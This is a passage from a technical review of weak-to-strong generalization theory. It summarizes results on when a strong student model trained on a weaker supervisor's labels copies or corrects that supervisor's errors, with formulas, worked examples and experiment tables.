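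$$u > q_w + r_w - \min\{1-r,\; p+1-2(q+r)\}$$

and to one half if $u$ is smaller. These are the two regimes, successful generalization and random guessing.

For example, when $n = 1{,}000$, a student with $p=2$, $q=1.1$ and $r=0.5$ has a million features, and a supervisor with $p_w=1.15$, $q_w=0.6$ and $r_w=0.5$ has about 2,800. Each has about 32 favored features. A favored feature has about 16 times the variance of an ordinary one in the student, but only 1.4 times in the supervisor.

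The threshold is $n^{1.3}$, or about 7,900 weak labels. The student would need about 4,000 correct labels, so it would fail with only the 1,000 that the supervisor trained on. The theorem covers up to about 63,000 weak labels in this case. It ignores constant factors, so these numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The proof tracks how much of the correct feature survives both rounds of training. On a new example, the student's score is a multiple of the correct feature plus independent noise. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two, the student's accuracy is

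$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan(\lambda)$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The supervisor's weights contain a little of the correct feature and a lot of noise spread over thousands of others. The student favors the correct feature more strongly, so with enough labels it picks out that feature, while the noise stays spread over the others.

In the successful regime, the student fits all of its training labels, including the nearly half that are wrong, but repeats almost none of the supervisor's errors on new examples. In the other regime, the student can fail without copying the supervisor, since a student that guesses independently repeats only about half of the supervisor's errors.

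Wu and Sahai expect a third regime, imitation, but don't prove that it exists. It should appear once there are many more weak labels than features, as in Zeinalpour and Najafi's model. It could also appear with fewer labels if the supervisor's errors lie in features that are moderately prominent in the student.

Wu and Sahai's simulations, with $n = 50$, agreed with the theorem in one setting where it predicts success and one where it predicts failure. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels. They point out that the sharp jump in the theorem exists only in the limit and depends on the correct answer following a single favored feature. In real tasks, they expect a change between two intermediate error rates.

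The supervisor in this theory makes errors mainly because it has too little data, so its errors are close to noise. The theorem therefore gives little information about a supervisor with a systematic misconception, such as a preference for longer replies. That kind of misconception may depend on a feature that is also prominent in the student.

### Errors that the student's main features can express

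*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a more general account. A supervisor makes errors where its main features can't express the correct answer. The student copies the part of that error that its own main features can express.

They treat fine-tuning as training a linear output layer on a fixed representation, with squared error and a penalty on large weights. They divide each representation into main features, which can be estimated reliably from the available data, and remaining features. The remaining features must have little effect on new examples, but they can still help a model memorize its training labels.

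Take the $n$ examples that the student trains on, and let $K_w$ be the $n \times n$ table of inner products between the supervisor's main features for each pair of examples. $K_s$ is the same table for the student. The two projection operators are

$$P_w = \tfrac1n K_w\left(\tfrac1n K_w + (\beta_w+\gamma_w) I\right)^{-1}, \qquad P_s = \tfrac1n K_s\left(\tfrac1n K_s + (\beta_s+\gamma_s) I\right)^{-1}$$

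Here $\beta$ is the penalty on large weights, and $\gamma$ is a similar restraint from the faint features. Each operator takes a list of $n$ labels and returns the part the model can express through its main features. The operator scales a pattern with strength $\lambda$ in the table $K/n$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta+\gamma)$. If $\beta+\gamma$ is 0.1, a pattern of strength 0.9 keeps 90% of its size, and one of strength 0.01 keeps about 9%.

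With $y$ as the list of correct labels, the argument has four steps.

1. The supervisor's predictions on the student's examples are approximately $P_w y$, so its errors have the pattern $(I-P_w)y$.
2. The student trains on these predictions. Its main features pick up $P_s P_w y$.
3. The strong ceiling trains on correct labels. Its main features pick up $P_s y$.
4. The difference between the ceiling and the student is $P_s(I-P_w)y$.

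The prediction gap is the mean squared difference between student and ceiling on new examples. For large samples,

$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \tfrac1n \left\| P_s(I-P_w)\,y \right\|^2$$

To compute the gap, we take the correct labels, remove what the supervisor can express, keep the part of the remainder that the student can express, and measure its size. The gap is relative to the strong ceiling, so it leaves out errors the student would have made even with correct labels. When penalties are small and the features are well-behaved, the student's total squared error is about the gap plus the ceiling's error.

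In Xue and colleagues' formula, a larger overlap makes the student worse relative to its ceiling. The student could have learned the patterns in this overlap from correct labels, but the weak labels don't contain them. By contrast, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes an overlap of this kind as the directions in which the student can correct its supervisor.

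### Fitting every weak label and still improving

In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, the correct label $y$ is a Gaussian number with variance 1. The student has $y$ itself as its only main feature. The supervisor's main feature mixes $y$ with unrelated noise $\zeta$, also of variance 1, and the signal $y$ makes up 0.6 of the variance:

$$\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$$

Both models also have a very large number of faint random features.

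The supervisor's best prediction is $\sqrt{0.6}$ times its feature, which is $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Its error is $-0.4y + 0.49\zeta$, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student can express the $y$ term but not the $\zeta$ term. It uses its faint features to memorize the $\zeta$ term for each training example, but this has almost no effect on its predictions for new examples, which are about $0.6y$.

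| Mean squared difference | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and correct label | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Student and correct label | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Student and supervisor | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The student fits the weak labels almost perfectly, yet its test error is 0.16, compared with the supervisor's 0.40. The misfit between student and supervisor on new data is 0.24, equal to the reduction in error. Misfit has to be measured on new examples because it is almost zero on the training examples, which could wrongly suggest that the student had become a copy of the supervisor.

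Training fit can also mislead in the other direction. In the formula for $P_s$, the explicit penalty $\beta_s$ and the restraint from faint features $\gamma_s$ appear only as a sum, so two students with the same main features and the same sum make about the same predictions on new examples, even if only one has memorized its training labels.

The student's remaining squared error of 0.16, which is 40% of the supervisor's, also doesn't have to mean that it copies the supervisor's wrong answers. If the task is to say whether $y$ is positive, the supervisor is wrong on about 22% of new examples. The student is right on almost all of those examples, because $0.6y$ has the same sign as $y$.

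If $\zeta$ were also one of the student's main features, the student would reproduce the weak labels on new examples too, and its error would be 0.40. The strong ceiling would still be almost perfect, since the correct labels don't depend on $\zeta$. A feature that is useless for the task can therefore raise the student's error if it helps predict the supervisor's mistakes.

Xue and colleagues criticize the expansion theory for attributing every correction to a failure to fit wrong training labels. This criticism seems too strong, because the expansion bound also allows the student to memorize training errors. The two theories differ more in their requirements. The expansion theory requires a student that treats neighboring examples alike, while Xue and colleagues' theory requires a linear output layer and main features that can be estimated reliably.

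### Predicting which supervisors teach best

The formula contains the correct labels, which a user of weak supervision wouldn't have. Xue and colleagues replace it with a score that can be computed from just the two pretrained models and unlabeled examples. The score is the operator norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$, the largest factor by which these two steps could scale any list of labels. The prediction gap is at most the score squared times the mean squared label.

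They tested whether students make more errors when the score is higher. Each test had one student and many supervisors.

| | Molecules | Embedding models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 150 small transformers | 22 text-embedding models | 28 smaller language models |
| Student | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Tasks | Three molecular properties | Two sets of moral judgments | SciQ, Amazon reviews, CosmosQA |
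| Weights trained | Output layer | Output layer | All |
| Settings for the score | Same for all tasks | Same for both tasks | Best of 98 for each task |

The rank correlation between the score and the student's error was high in all three tests. The settings determine which features count as main ones and how strong the restraint $\beta+\gamma$ is. For the embedding models, the correlation usually stayed positive under other settings, though it was sometimes much lower.

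For Qwen-7B, choosing the best of 98 combinations on each dataset inflates the reported correlations. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 on all three datasets. With 28 independent supervisors, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because several supervisors belong to the same model families. Still, tuning alone is unlikely to have produced the relationship.

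The score also predicted student error better than simpler measures did. Among the smaller language models, it still predicted error well, while the size of a supervisor's internal representation and the number of its main features did not. In the molecular test, some narrow supervisors produced better students than wider ones, probably because they had more pretraining, and the score reflected this.

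The Qwen-7B test has the weakest theoretical support. The theory assumes a fixed representation and squared error, but the experimenters fine-tuned all of the student's weights with cross-entropy. They calculated the score from activations throughout the pretrained networks, after activations from the last layer alone gave worse results. They call this a simple heuristic and a proof of concept. The student also trained on each example only once, so it probably didn't fit its weak labels closely, and the test provides little evidence about benign overfitting.

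The score predicts total student error across supervisors, not individual errors. Xue and colleagues didn't measure how often the student repeated its supervisor's mistakes.

A supervisor with better features gets a better score, but it probably also gives more accurate labels, which usually produce a better student. Xue and colleagues compare the score with size and dimension but not with the supervisor's accuracy, so the tests don't establish that the errors both models can represent determine how well the student does. Each test also keeps the student fixed, so the tests can't show how changing the student's features would change what it inherits.

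The theory could make predictions about individual examples. The list $P_s(I-P_w)y$ has one entry per example, and a large entry means that weak labels should move the student far from the strong ceiling on that example. An experimenter who knows the correct labels could calculate these entries on held-out data and check whether copied errors are concentrated where the entries are large.

### Errors that pass through during training

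Theoretical work from 2026 examines what the student inherits as it trains, but none of the papers below tests its theory on language models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study linear regression in which both models see every training example only once. With unlimited weak labels, their student still trails the strong ceiling by

$$\tfrac12 \left\| \Pi_S \Pi_T^{\perp} w_* \right\|^2$$

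Here $w_*$ is the correct function, $\Pi_T^{\perp}$ keeps what the supervisor can't express, and $\Pi_S$ keeps what the student can. This is nearly identical to Xue and colleagues' formula. The factor of one half comes from how Wu and colleagues define the error.

They also analyze the noise that a supervisor picks up from limited training data. The student learns directions with high variance first. It copies all of the supervisor's noise in the directions it has already learned, but only a small fraction in the others. With more training, it learns more directions and so copies more noise, which agrees with the late accuracy decline in Medvedev and colleagues' theory.

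Stopping too early is also costly. Suppose the correct function uses only the first $k_0$ directions, the supervisor trained on $N$ examples, and the student has learned $k$ directions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student's error scales as

$$\frac{k}{N} + \left(\frac{k_0}{k}\right)^{2\alpha_S} N^{-(\alpha_T-1)/\alpha_T}$$

The exponents $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha_T$ describe how quickly variance falls from one direction to the next in the student and the supervisor. The first term is noise the student has copied, and the second is the damped remainder. With $N = 10{,}000$, $k_0 = 10$, $\alpha_S = 1.5$ and $\alpha_T = 2$, the sum is 0.011 for $k = 10$, about 0.003 for $k = 20$ and 0.010 for $k = 100$. The supervisor's own error is about 0.01 on this scale, so the student has lost its advantage by $k = 100$.

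The guarantee that the student beats its supervisor assumes that both models can express the whole correct function, so the supervisor's errors come only from noise. The result explains how a student filters out these accidental errors, but it doesn't show that the student can correct errors caused by something the supervisor can't represent.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and on vision models, including one that estimates people's ages from photographs. In the synthetic runs, the student did best partway through training. In the vision experiments, the student's learned weights were concentrated in relatively few directions, as the theory assumes. These experiments didn't measure which of the supervisor's errors the student copied.

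These analyses keep the student's features fixed, but fine-tuning a whole language model can change them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a two-layer network that learns its features from a weak reward model. The correct reward is a sum of several components, each depending on one direction in the input. The student has learned from pretraining which small subspace contains the right direction for the task, but not which direction it is. The weak model has learned the direction approximately.

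Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the direction in about $s^{3/2}$ training steps, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace. If $s$ is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 steps, regardless of the dimension of the full input. This supports the idea that weak labels can bring out knowledge the student already has. The weak model's errors still limit the result, because the theorem allows an error in the student's direction at least as large as the largest of three quantities: the weak model's error in predicting the reward, its error in the direction, and the share of training inputs that belong to other tasks.

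They also prove that the student keeps its features for other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning on the correct reward can destroy them when the tasks are related. But the two setups differ in more than their labels. The weak-to-strong student trains on a transformed version of the weak reward, with inputs almost entirely from the relevant subspace. Standard fine-tuning uses inputs from all directions and no transformation. The benefit may therefore come from the inputs and the transformation, so it isn't evidence that weak labels themselves are safer. The experiments used only synthetic data.

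### When the more accurate supervisor teaches worse

If a student inherits only the errors it can express, equally accurate supervisors can pass on very different amounts of error, as in Li and Cai's construction. Their November 2026 paper also works out what this means for choosing among several supervisors.

A less accurate supervisor can be the better teacher if the student can represent less of its error. In a made-up example, supervisor A has a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent only 1, and supervisor B has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. A student trained by A therefore inherits an error of 1, compared with 4 for a student trained by B.

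The same problem affects averaging. If the two supervisors' errors are uncorrelated, the average with the most accurate labels gives A a weight of 2/7 and B a weight of 5/7, and the student inherits an error of about 2.1. The best weights for the student are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and they reduce the inherited error to 0.8. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two inherited errors can be arbitrarily large.

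Even unlimited unlabeled data may not be enough to find the best weights, but a modest number of correct labels can be enough to estimate them. If the students are already trained, the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most $v^2(k-1)/n$, where $k$ is the number of supervisors, $n$ is the number of correct labels, and $v^2$ bounds the mean squared label. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. With five supervisors, $v^2 = 1$ and 400 correct labels, it is 0.01.

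These results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. In Li and Cai's synthetic experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai constructed these errors and leave open whether real supervisors' errors are structured enough to lower the correlation this much.
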